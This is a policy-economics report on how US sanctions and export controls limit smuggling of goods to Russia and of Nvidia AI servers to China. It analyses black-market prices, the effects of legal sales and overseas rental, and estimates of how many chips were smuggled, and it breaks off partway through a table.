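The threat works well on banks because they earn little from each payment and could lose far more. Suppose a bank earns $10,000 for handling a $1 million payment and would lose $100 million if it were cut off from dollars. The payment is worth handling only if the chance of punishment is below one in 10,000, whereas the smuggler in the earlier example would accept a 45 per cent chance of later detection. A bank also can't close and reopen under another name, as a front company can. A small local bank with no dollar business has much less to fear.

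The law firm Cleary Gottlieb wrote that banks in Turkey, China, the UAE and Central Asia reportedly began delaying or refusing Russian payments after the order. Turkish exports to Russia were still trending down in June 2024, according to jpkoning.

India provides the clearest example of a fall in volume. In 2023 it sent Russia roughly $1 million to $10 million a month of one tier of priority goods, which includes electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras. Risinger and colleagues report that these monthly exports reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. In July the US deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, had reportedly sent India's banking association a thinly veiled threat against banks that financed such trade. In September exports fell to $7 million. The August peak may have consisted of orders already under way. Risinger and colleagues think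 that efforts by Russia and India to balance their trade also played a smaller part in the fall, and one episode isn't enough to separate the effect of those efforts from that of the threat.

Prices did not respond in the same way. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium Russia paid China after the December 2023 order, relative to either China's other customers or the world price. The premium had already doubled in 2023, when Chinese sales to Russia rose sharply, and it kept rising as Russia became more dependent on China. If banks refuse to handle some deals, volume can fall without any change in the price of the deals that go through. Mark-ups therefore seem a poor guide to whether a particular enforcement measure has worked, although they may show how scarce a good has become over several years.

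Banks limited evasion even before the order. Exporters of some goods usually ask for a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once the seller presents the shipping documents, and the banks on both sides have to check the customer. Chupilkin and colleagues found that exports of banned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose much less for goods that typically depend on letters of credit, though these goods may also be harder to reroute for other reasons. Banks' systems don't usually record a shipment's route or unit price, so a bank can miss warning signs in the documents it handles.

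The threat of sanctions can also reduce trade that no government has banned. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Threat of Sanctions*, estimated that trade with Russia fell many months before bans took effect, and that it also fell for many goods that were never sanctioned. A government that wants only to stop diversion would see the loss of trade in those goods as a drawback.

Similar pressure could work on banks in Southeast Asia that serve pass-through companies, since few smugglers can pay for hundreds of servers without a bank. But a front company formed last month won't be on any list of names that banks check. Threatening the large Chinese banks that serve the final buyers would also do much more diplomatic and economic damage than warning India's banks did.

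### Cheap parts and costly servers

Many of the chips in Russian weapons cost a few dollars, have ordinary civilian uses and come from several makers. A courier can carry thousands of them in a suitcase. Before the war, the Netherlands was Russia's main source of priority integrated circuits and sent it about $20 million worth a month. That amount would buy 40 AI servers at $500,000 each. A cluster of 10,000 H100s takes 1,250 servers and would cost about $625 million, more than the value of two and a half years of those Dutch shipments.

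Western countries sell so many ordinary electronics to Hong Kong, Turkey and the UAE that Risinger and colleagues consider it unrealistic to separate lawful sales from goods that go on to Russia. A large order, such as one for 1,250 AI servers, is much easier to notice.

Russia could also buy many goods from other manufacturers. By 2025 China supplied 95 per cent of Russia's reported imports of static converters, which change one form of electric current into another. Chinese makers did not replace Western processors and controllers to the same degree. Hong Kong took over that trade, probably in part by re-exporting Western chips, but its monthly sales of priority integrated circuits to Russia barely match what the Netherlands alone used to send. Processors are the goods on the list most like AI accelerators, and their case suggests that controls reduce supply more when the buyer has no other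 manufacturer to turn to.

A partial shortage can hurt a weapons maker less than a company training AI models. A missile needs a limited number of chips, so even a much smaller flow can keep a weapons factory running. Ukrainian authorities still regularly find Western components in Russian weapons. For a company training AI models, each server adds computing power, so halving the number of smuggled servers halves the computing power gained from smuggling. Controls on AI accelerators can therefore achieve a good deal without stopping the trade completely.

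## Nvidia server prices in China, 2022 to 2026

In late 2025 an eight-chip B300 server cost about a seventh more in China than in the United States. A year later, sellers in Shenzhen were asking five or six times the US price. Like Russia's mark-ups, Chinese server prices are a poor guide to the effect of any one enforcement measure, because they can jump when fewer servers are reaching China or when Chinese companies want more of them.

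### The price record

Renting banned Nvidia chips used to be cheap in China. In 2024 the Financial Times found Chinese data centres renting out servers with eight A100 chips for $6 an hour, less than the US rate, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Some of those chips had reached China before the export controls of October 2022, and smugglers were bringing in many more.

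By July 2025 an eight-chip B200 server cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan in China, which DigiTimes put at about 50 per cent above the standard price. One distributor, Gate of the Era, had reportedly sold several hundred of these servers for nearly $400 million. The evidence from that month is better than most because, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025), the Financial Times used sales contracts and company filings as well as interviews.

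Nvidia began shipping the B300 that September. On 30 April 2026, Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), reporting for Reuters, were the first to say that it cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China. Their four industry sources said it had cost about 4 million yuan late in 2025. In June, traders told the Financial Times that the price was more than 8 million yuan, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*.

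Caijing's *倒卖B300* (2026), a Chinese magazine article about resellers of Nvidia B300 servers, recorded quotes of more than 15 million yuan in September and more than 17 million on 10 October. In early November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a price of $2.8 million. The Washington Post then found B300 servers on open sale in Shenzhen for up to $3.4 million. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) put that price at five to six times the US level. The South China Morning Post reported $3 million, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (Fang, 2026).

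The table converts yuan at about 7 to the dollar for 2025 and 6.7 to 6.8 for 2026. Where a report gave no US price, the ratio uses $550,000.

| Date | Server | Price in China | US price | Ratio | First report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | 3–3.5m yuan ($420,000–490,000) | $280,000–330,000 (implied) | 1.5 | Financial Times, in DigiTimes |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4m yuan ($570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 | Reuters (Pan and colleagues) |
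| April 2026 | B300 | 7m yuan ($1.0m) | $550,000 | 1.9 | Reuters (Pan and colleagues) |
| June 2026 | B300 | over 8m yuan ($1.2m) | $400,000 | 2.9 | Financial Times, in OODA Loop |
| September 2026 | B300 | over 15m yuan ($2.2m) | $550,000 | 4.1 | Caijing |
| 10 October 2026 | B300 | over 17m yuan ($2.5m) | $550,000 | 4.6 | Caijing |
| Early November 2026 | B300 | $2.8m | not given | 5.1 | Downing |
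| Late November 2026 | B300 | up to $3.4m | $570,000–680,000 (implied) | 5–6 | Washington Post, in Ferreira |
| Early December 2026 | B300 | $3m | not given | 5.5 | South China Morning Post, in Fang |

Reported US prices for nominally the same server vary considerably. The Financial Times' US price of $400,000 accounts for most of the apparent rise in the ratio of Chinese to US prices, from 1.9 in April to 2.9 in June. With Reuters' US price of $550,000, the June ratio is 2.1. Some of the variation in US prices may be real, since builders sell the server in different configurations and memory has become more expensive.

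The official US price is also lower than what a server is worth to a buyer who needs it now. New B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to supply-chain sources cited in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). Part of the Shenzhen premium therefore pays for immediate delivery, and an American with a spare server could probably charge for that too.

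### Quotes and actual deals

Nearly all of these figures are asking prices, and contract prices can be much lower. In September, when sellers wanted more than 15 million yuan for a B300 server in stock, Caijing saw a purchase contract at 10.3 million yuan for delivery in four to eight weeks. The contract price is about $1.5 million, or 2.8 times the US price, compared with 4.1 times for the asking price.

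The contract price also included the 13 per cent value-added tax that China charges on ordinary goods imported from Hong Kong. Without it, the server would have cost about 9.1 million yuan. In early August the intermediary who supplied the contract had quoted $1.35 million, which is also about 9.1 million yuan. Caijing reports that the price rose by about a million yuan in the month between that quote and the September contract, but if the quote excluded tax, the price hardly changed.

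Buyers pay less under these contracts partly because sellers often break them. Under the September contract, a seller who resold the promised servers to someone else had to refund the buyer and pay a 30 per cent penalty. Breaking the contract is therefore profitable once the price of a server in stock exceeds 13.4 million yuan, which is 1.3 times the contract price. At 15 million, the seller would keep 11.9 million after the penalty, 1.6 million more than from honouring the contract.

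One reseller told Caijing that the servers in stock in Shenzhen had all come from broken contracts. If he is roughly right, the highest quotes come from a small part of the market, and most smuggled servers sell for less.

Many quotes come from people who have no server to sell. That reseller spent two months in Shenzhen without closing a deal. He waited outside a hotel where he had heard a B300 owner was staying, and found 40 or 50 people there, all middlemen like himself. A would-be buyer sent him forged bank records. A seller offered him one server if he ordered eight more for later delivery. Former restaurateurs, gold dealers and beauty-salon owners had joined the trade, and most knew little about what they were selling.

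Some of the hardware exists. Another middleman visited three Hong Kong warehouses in September and counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100s and more than ten H200s. But by early December, resellers in Shenzhen said they had run out of B300s and buyers would have to take older models, according to Fang. If nobody can deliver a B300, a $3 million quote is only a seller's opinion of what one would sell for. Traders who talk to reporters also gain if buyers believe servers are scarce.

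### Events around the price rises

Reuters' sources blamed the rise from 4 million to 7 million yuan on a crackdown and strong demand. Prices had been climbing since early 2026 and rose faster after US prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder in March. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened investigations, which closed some of the routes traders had relied on, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Several traders told the Financial Times that supplies had shrunk, and one said the work was becoming riskier for intermediaries, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*.

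The Chinese government also contributed to the shortage. Its customs officers blocked the H200, which Washington had approved for sale, so buyers who might have settled for a legal chip kept buying on the black market.

Demand was growing quickly over the same months. Pan and colleagues reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese AI models' share of worldwide use of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) rose from 5 per cent in March 2025 to 32 per cent in March 2026. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that usage in February and March was six or seven times as high as in December. The companies probably needed more servers to handle the growth, but not necessarily six or seven times as many, because they may have had idle machines or made their software more efficient.

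The largest jump came well after the March charges, when quotes rose from about 8 million yuan in June to more than 15 million in September. The crackdown could still have caused some of this rise, since servers ordered before a route closed would have kept arriving for two or three months. Taiwanese prosecutors also charged nine people in August. But by then many speculators had entered the market, and computing power was scarce worldwide.

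Nvidia's own restrictions came too late to explain most of the rise. In early November, it reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*), but sellers in Shenzhen were already asking $2.5 million in early October. After the US licence rule of 19 November, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). The quotes that followed, between $3 million and $3.4 million, were 7 to 21 per cent above the early November figure. This increase was small compared with the summer's, although a suspension would take months to have its full effect.

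### Old servers and the worldwide shortage

Prices for older machines help show whether demand was rising as well as supply falling. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and many of those in China must have arrived years ago, so a crackdown on smuggling does little to reduce their number. Yet Tom's Hardware reported that the price of an A100 server rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 in June 2026. The price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that start-ups use to run language models, rose from about 50,000 yuan in January to as much as 130,000.

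The A100 server tripled in price and the workstation card cost 2.6 times as much as before, while the B300 server only doubled. Rising demand for any usable chip fits these figures better than the crackdown alone, which should have raised the B300's price most because smugglers were its only source. But buyers who couldn't find or afford a B300 probably also bought cheaper machines instead, which would raise the price of old servers even if total demand hadn't changed.

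Rents outside China show how much of the increase was worldwide. An index published by Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that tracks more than 200 data-centre companies, put the rent for one B300 chip at $4.55 an hour in late November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, a rise of 70 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). Smuggling into China had nothing to do with this rise.

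If the price of a Chinese server had risen only as fast as those rents, it would have gone from 4 million yuan to about 6.8 million. The October quote of 17 million is 2.5 times that, and the September contract price is 1.5 times. Something particular to China must account for the rest. Reduced smuggling may be one cause, but Chinese demand may also have grown faster than demand elsewhere, and some buyers hoped to resell at a profit.

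### Rents in China and abroad

Rents are in some ways a better measure than server prices, because customers pay them every month for machines that demonstrably work. Pan and colleagues reported that B300 servers in China rented for as much as 190,000 yuan a month in April, or about $4.80 per chip-hour for eight chips over 730 hours.

| Date | Rent in China | Rent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, A100 | $0.75 per chip-hour | Higher in the US |
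| April 2026, B300 | Up to $4.80 per chip-hour, on a one-year contract | Between $4.55 (November 2025) and $7.72 (October 2026) |
| June 2026, various chips | Equal to US rents or above them | |
| Late November 2026, B300 | Up nearly 10% since mid-November | $7.19 per chip-hour, down 7% since the end of October |

By June, when the Financial Times surveyed server rents in China and the United States, renting was no longer cheaper in China. Rents in the two countries were roughly level, although a server cost at least twice as much to buy in China. Many Chinese data centres had probably bought their machines before prices rose. Chinese companies could also rent servers abroad, which limited what data centres in China could charge. Many large technology companies had another reason to rent, because they avoided owning Nvidia hardware for fear of US sanctions.

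In November rents began to rise in China while they fell abroad. Fang attributes the rise in China to the new US rule on remote access, which pushed customers who could no longer rent abroad into the domestic market. Meanwhile, data centres elsewhere in Asia were looking for American tenants to replace Chinese ones. A worldwide change in demand would have moved both rents the same way, so the split is the clearest sign in the record of a restriction taking effect. It is evidence that Chinese customers lost access to foreign servers, but not that smugglers brought in fewer. Foreign rents had also started to slip in October, before the rule.

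The rule left a surplus outside China. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC, reported that sellers have offered thousands of B300 chips intended for data centres serving Chinese customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also described a sudden oversupply. These servers would sell for several times as much in Shenzhen, so something is keeping most of them out, whether fear of prosecution, Nvidia's vetting or the lack of a trusted route. But the rule was only days old, and smugglers could still buy the unwanted servers in Southeast Asia.

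The highest quotes also look doubtful when compared with rents. In April, a Chinese data centre that paid 7 million yuan for a server and charged the top rent would have needed 37 months to recover the purchase price, not counting electricity. To recover $3.4 million in three years, a buyer would have to keep the server rented all the time at about $16 per chip-hour, more than twice the foreign rent in November. A few buyers might pay that much to keep sensitive work on their own machines, or because they expect to resell, but an ordinary rental business couldn't.

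### Working back from price to quantity

A higher price means fewer sales only if demand stays the same. If demand has a constant elasticity e, the quantity sold changes by

Q2 / Q1 = D × (P2 / P1)^e

where P1 and P2 are the old and new prices and D is the growth in demand, meaning how many times as many servers buyers would take if the price hadn't changed. Suppose the price triples, the elasticity is −0.5 and demand is unchanged, so D is 1. Sales are then 3 to the power −0.5, or 0.58 times what they were, a fall of 42 per cent. If demand has doubled in the meantime, sales have risen by 15 per cent despite the higher price.

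The table shows the change in the number of servers sold when the price triples.

| Elasticity | Demand unchanged | Demand up by half | Demand doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −42% | −13% | +15% |
| −1 | −67% | −50% | −33% |
| −1.5 | −81% | −71% | −62% |

At a price elasticity of −0.5, a 73 per cent growth in demand would cancel the effect of a tripled price on the quantity bought. Chinese demand may well have grown that much in a year when foreign rents rose by 70 per cent and token use at three large Chinese AI developers multiplied in a few months. The price record is therefore consistent with either a large fall in smuggling or a small rise.

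The elasticity of −0.5 is also a guess. It comes from illegal drugs, and nobody has a comparable estimate for banned AI chips. In the first half of 2026 demand was probably not very elastic, because buyers had few good alternatives. Huawei's Ascend 950PR was available only in limited numbers, and its software lagged well behind Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware. Demand should become more elastic as Chinese chips improve. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic suppliers, according to a Reuters report that Fang cites.

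The choice of price affects the sales estimate, though less than the growth in demand does. With unchanged demand and an elasticity of −0.5, a rise from 4 million yuan in late 2025 to the September contract price implies 38 per cent fewer sales. A rise to the September quote for a server in stock implies 48 per cent fewer.

Prices give a rough upper limit on the risk of interception that smugglers think they face, because above the break-even rate they would expect to lose money. If the route cost $50,000 and the penalty was $1 million, a smuggler who bought a server for $500,000 in late 2025 and sold it for $570,000 would lose money if the authorities intercepted more than about 1 shipment in 75. If he had paid only $400,000, the break-even rate would be about 1 in 13. Either way, smugglers at the end of 2025 seem to have thought that they were very unlikely to lose a shipment.

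By April 2026, when a server sold for $1 million in China and $550,000 in the United States, the ceiling on the share of shipments lost had risen to about 20 per cent. At the late-November price of $3.4 million, it would be 64 per cent. Smugglers are unlikely to have kept finding suppliers and lenders while losing nearly two shipments in three. If anybody was paying that price, most of the gap was therefore probably a premium for having a server that almost nobody else could supply.

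## Legal sales and overseas rental as substitutes for smuggling

If much of the Shenzhen price comes from scarcity, the US government could lower it without catching any smugglers, by letting Chinese companies legally buy or rent more computing power. Since 2025 it has both expanded and restricted legal access. It stopped sales of a weak chip and then allowed them again, approved sales of a stronger one in return for a share of the proceeds, and restricted the rental of servers abroad.

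### The H20 ban of 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS barred the A800 and H800 in October 2023. It performs about 15 per cent as many operations per second as an H100, which put it just under the new limits. But its memory is fast, which matters more for running models than for training them. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when BIS began to require a licence for them.

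The Financial Times found that smugglers brought at least $1 billion worth of more advanced Nvidia chips into China over the next three months. The B200 sales began in May, about a month after the new restriction (Export Compliance Daily, *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year*, 2025). Distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui also sold H100s and H200s, according to a Reuters story (Singh, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*, 2025). Reuters could not verify the findings itself.

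In July Nvidia said that Washington would let it sell H20s again. Tom's Hardware reported that the black market then went quieter, though some buyers still wanted the faster chips. Notebookcheck reported that resellers noticed a dip in B200 trade.

Smuggling would follow this pattern if lawful and smuggled chips competed for the same buyers, but the evidence is only suggestive. The $1 billion covers only the months of the ban, and nobody has a matching count for the months before or after. The B200 was also a new product, and Epoch AI points out that, according to the Super Micro indictment, diversions of B200s began in April, the same month as the ban. Smugglers might therefore have sold just as many if H20 sales had continued.

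TrendForce (2025), citing the Chinese news service Cailian, reported that H20s also stayed on the market during the ban, at high prices, and that sources expected little change once it ended. Nvidia planned to sell only its existing stock. If buyers could still find H20s in June, the ban gave them less reason to switch to smuggled B200s than the timing suggests.

The two chips also had partly different customers. The largest Chinese technology companies were wary of owning smuggled hardware, so the black market mainly served independent data centres, smaller companies and organisations already on US blacklists, according to Notebookcheck. The large companies may still have used smuggled chips by renting them from those data centres.

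For training, the H20 was a poor substitute for smuggled chips. In July 2025 a distributor quoted 1.25 million yuan for an H20 server, when a smuggled B200 server cost 3 million to 3.5 million. The H20 server had the computing power of about 1.2 H100s and the B200 server that of about 20, so the smuggled machine provided six or seven times as much computing power per yuan. When running models, however, memory speed is often the limit, and where it was, the H20 server was better value. An H20 reads its memory about half as fast as a B200, but its server cost well under half as much. Legal H20s could therefore draw customers away from smugglers among buyers who wanted to run models, but hardly any among those who wanted to train them.

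Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over suspicions, which Nvidia denied, that H20 chips could be tracked and switched off remotely. In August the US government agreed to license H20 sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but China then restricted imports and lawful sales did not resume. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether the black market recovered as a result.

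### The H200 and the 25 per cent fee

In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 matches the H100 in operations per second and has faster memory, so it competes with smuggled chips much more directly than the H20 did.

BIS set the terms on 13 January 2026 and reviews each application individually. Sellers must show that the exports won't leave US customers short, and they may send China no more than half their US sales volume of the product. An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips, and the buyer must have security measures, including protection against remote use by prohibited parties. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing.

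Buyers also needed permission from Beijing, which mostly withheld it. In early 2026 Chinese customs held H200s at the border, and the government told technology companies to pause their purchases. Companies that needed the chips urgently began contacting resellers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* put the price of a smuggled eight-chip server at about $330,000, 50 per cent above Nvidia's list price for China. The list price was therefore about $220,000 a server, or $27,500 a chip, but hardly anybody could buy legally at that price.

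By July BIS had approved about ten Chinese buyers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the number of chips shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, although Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000 (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). At the list price, the US share of those two deliveries would be about $138 million.

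Accounts differ on where the chips went. A Reuters summary of the Financial Times' reporting, carried by Deccan Chronicle, says that small batches entered the mainland, while Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest outside it to protect Chinese chipmakers. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) says that the chips could go only as far as Hong Kong. The first account is probably right, since *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes Chinese import licences for individual deliveries.

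*Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (EconoTimes, 2026) estimated in November that a much larger stock, about 600,000 H200s, was waiting in Hong Kong, but that figure looks too high. Those chips would cost $16.5 billion at the list price, yet *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Nvidia was forecasting no data-centre revenue from China. BIS also counts Hong Kong as part of China, so the shipments Kessler called "trivial" in July included those to Hong Kong.

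US approval did not bring prices down. By late October a mainland quote for an H200 server was roughly three times its level a year earlier, EconoTimes reported. That month a supplier won a tender to sell two H200 cards to Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the US Entity List, for 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each, about 2.4 times the list price at the start of the year. The comparison is rough because the cards were a different version from those in eight-chip servers and the tender doesn't list their source. But a university on the Entity List couldn't expect to buy through Nvidia's licensed channel, and would have had to pay whatever resellers asked even if Beijing had allowed imports.

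### Renting servers abroad

A Chinese company can also use a B300 by renting one overseas. Until November 2026, a non-Chinese data centre in Malaysia could lawfully buy servers and rent them to a customer in Shenzhen. Wccftech, citing the Financial Times, reported that Tencent used B200s and B300s in Japan and Australia this way through the data-centre company Datasection. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that such rental was generally permitted, subject to checks on the customer and the use. Morrison Foerster says BIS has since made "contestable" claims about the legal status of some earlier arrangements.

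Cheap rental abroad limits what a company will pay for a smuggled server. At the late-November rate of $7.19 per chip-hour, an eight-chip B300 server costs about $504,000 a year to rent, or $1.5 million for three years. A company that needs the server for three years and can rent freely has little reason to pay more than that to own one, especially since an owner also pays for electricity and gets no support from Nvidia. The contract price that Caijing saw in Shenzhen in September was also about $1.5 million, though this may be a coincidence. Asking prices of $3 million or more make sense only for buyers who can't rent abroad, won't put sensitive work on foreign machines, or hope to resell.

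BIS filed its rule on remote access on 16 November and put it into force three days later. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around the export restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule formally controls the chips rather than remote access to them. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. About 300 B200s, in 38 servers, would reach that limit.

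Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts the machines in linked data centres together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work between networked sites. The rule also applies when a data centre starts using chips it already owns for such customers. Operators who were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

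The surplus of B300s abroad and the rise in Chinese rents both appeared within days. Stan reported that the president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, told CNBC that the rule had directly caused the surge of chips for sale and that one seller had named it as the reason. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business. That sum would rent about 25,000 B300 servers for a year at the late-November rate, though some of the business probably wasn't rental to Chinese customers.

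Some of those customers will now look for servers inside China, which raises the price smugglers can charge. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to train models at home and run them abroad. Smugglers may also buy the unwanted servers abroad. Somebody who can sell for $3 million would care little about a discount but would value immediate availability, since new B300 orders take months to arrive.

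The new licence requirement for Southeast Asia and Brazil partly closes this route, because it also covers transfers within a country. An owner in Malaysia who sells surplus servers to a local company without a licence breaks US law, even if the servers never move. Some sellers don't seem to be deterred. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) describes an offer to Russian buyers after the rule took effect, although the rule had reportedly unsettled the reseller. A vendor in Shenzhen said that he also sold to Russians and Iranians, according to Stan. Nobody has yet shown that surplus servers are reaching China in large numbers.

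### A fee or a ban

Supporters of lawful sales argue that a fee beats a ban because it takes away the smuggler's profit. The same argument appears in the theory of taxing rather than banning drugs. In a rough calculation based on the H200 terms, a server that costs $500,000 where it is already legal would sell lawfully in China for $667,000 if the US government took 25 per cent of the proceeds and the seller passed on the whole fee. A smuggler can't charge more than that, so after spending $50,000 on the route he makes at most $117,000. With a $1 million penalty, he breaks even if the authorities intercept 7 per cent of his shipments. If the ban keeps the Shenzhen price at $3 million, he breaks even if they intercept 61 per cent.

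A lower fee would deter smuggling even more. At about 9 per cent, the lawful price would be only $50,000 above the price abroad. The smuggling route costs the same amount, so smuggling would not be profitable even without enforcement.

Legal sales can replace smuggling only for chips and customers that both Washington and Beijing allow. The H200 fee had little effect on smuggling because Beijing kept most of the chips out. The B300 also remained banned, and buyers on the Entity List could not count on a licence. A buyer who wants a B300 will choose a legal H200 instead only if the price difference makes up for the lower performance.

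Critics reply that lawful sales supply the computing power that the ban is meant to withhold. Lawful sales reduce the total reaching China only if they displace smuggled chips with more computing power than the lawful chips add. A B200 has about 17 times the computing power of an H20 and 2.5 times that of an H200, so sales lower the total if buyers replace each smuggled B200 with fewer than 17 H20s or with at most two H200s.

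Legal H20 sales probably gave China about as much computing power as the smuggling they could have replaced. Epoch AI estimates that China imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s before the ban. Those imports took at most 15 months, ending in April 2025, so they averaged at least about 44,000 a quarter. Epoch AI also converts the $1 billion of smuggled chips reported by the Financial Times into about 44,000 H100-equivalents. So even if legal H20s had replaced all of those smuggled chips, China would have ended up with about the same computing power. This comparison leaves out the H20's stronger memory and any smuggling the newspaper didn't find.

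If the ten or so approved buyers had each received 100,000 H200s, China would have gained about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents. Full use of the H200 licences would therefore have increased China's computing power even if it had ended smuggling altogether.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, similarly finds that H200 sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but do not change China's drive to replace American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives, according to China Money Network. But Beijing turned away H20 and H200 chips that Chinese companies wanted, partly to protect domestic chipmakers, which counts against the idea that sales would reverse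 the push for alternatives.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued against selling a stronger chip, the B30A. It estimated that a Chinese training cluster built from B30As would cost only about 20 per cent more than an equally powerful one built from B300s. It also warned that if factories can't make more chips, sales to China reduce the supply for customers in the United States and elsewhere. A fee doesn't solve that problem unless it is high enough to make Chinese buyers stop buying.

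Rental abroad falls between the two policies. It reduces the demand for smuggled servers, as a fee does, but the machines stay where their owner can cut off a customer. BIS restricted it because it still gives Chinese companies the computing power to train models while the contract lasts. The 90-day deadline shows the advantage over a sale, because the US government can press a data centre in Malaysia to end a contract but has no similar way to cut off access to a server in Shenzhen.

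## How many chips are smuggled and what share is detected

The US government hasn't published a count of the AI chips smuggled into China, so outsiders have to estimate the number from court cases, news stories and sellers' advertisements. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the AI computing power in China, and the range would run from about a fifth to nearly three-fifths.

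Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then find a buyer, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, once from known diversions and once from sales in China. Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to show how much the results vary.

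### Scaling up from the known cases

The diversion estimate starts from twelve alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, ranging from one involving a college student and six chips to the Super Micro prosecution, which involves about 80,000. Together they cover 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, since many were B200s, each counted as 2.5 H100s. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about nine-tenths of the H100-equivalent total.

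Some of these chips may never have reached China. The Super Micro indictment explicitly places only $510 million of the $2.5 billion worth of servers there, though it also alleges that most of them were diverted to China. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth got through. In the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia's auditors couldn't find about 50,000 chips, it allows for anything from none to all of them. It also assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80 per cent accurate overall. The estimate then follows from

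total smuggled = alleged chips that really reached China / share of smuggling detected

A rough estimate uses the middle of each range. Three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others come to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Eighty per cent of that is 153,000, and dividing by a detected share of 25 per cent gives about 610,000. The simulation, which draws from the whole of each range, gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

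### The assumed detection share

Epoch AI bases its 25 per cent detection figure on research into other hidden offences, which put detection at 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is more like these offences than like drug trafficking because it involves financial deception, and adds that catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier shipments.

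The comparison with tax fraud is reasonable but weak. A tax authority knows who most of its taxpayers are, and a large company has auditors and shareholders who may notice fraud, while a month-old shell company in Malaysia has neither. However, chip smugglers have to buy from a small number of suppliers, and journalists have investigated chip smuggling for years, which makes detection more likely. The true share detected could easily be higher or lower than 25 per cent.

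Epoch AI gives the 90 per cent range for this share as 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. The simulation probably used the footnote's range, because that range matches the footnote's median of 24.5 per cent. If the share is as likely to be double its median as half of it, the median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends, which is 24.5 per cent for 10 to 60 and 28 per cent for 10 to 80. Using the wider range would lower the central diversion estimate by about 13 per cent.

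The table shows how the estimated total of smuggled chips depends on the share detected. The middle column is based on 132,000 known H100-equivalents, the number that gives Epoch AI's median if 25 per cent of smuggled chips are detected. The last column assumes that every alleged chip reached China.

| Share detected | Total if 132,000 known H100-equivalents arrived | Total if all 282,000 arrived |
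|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
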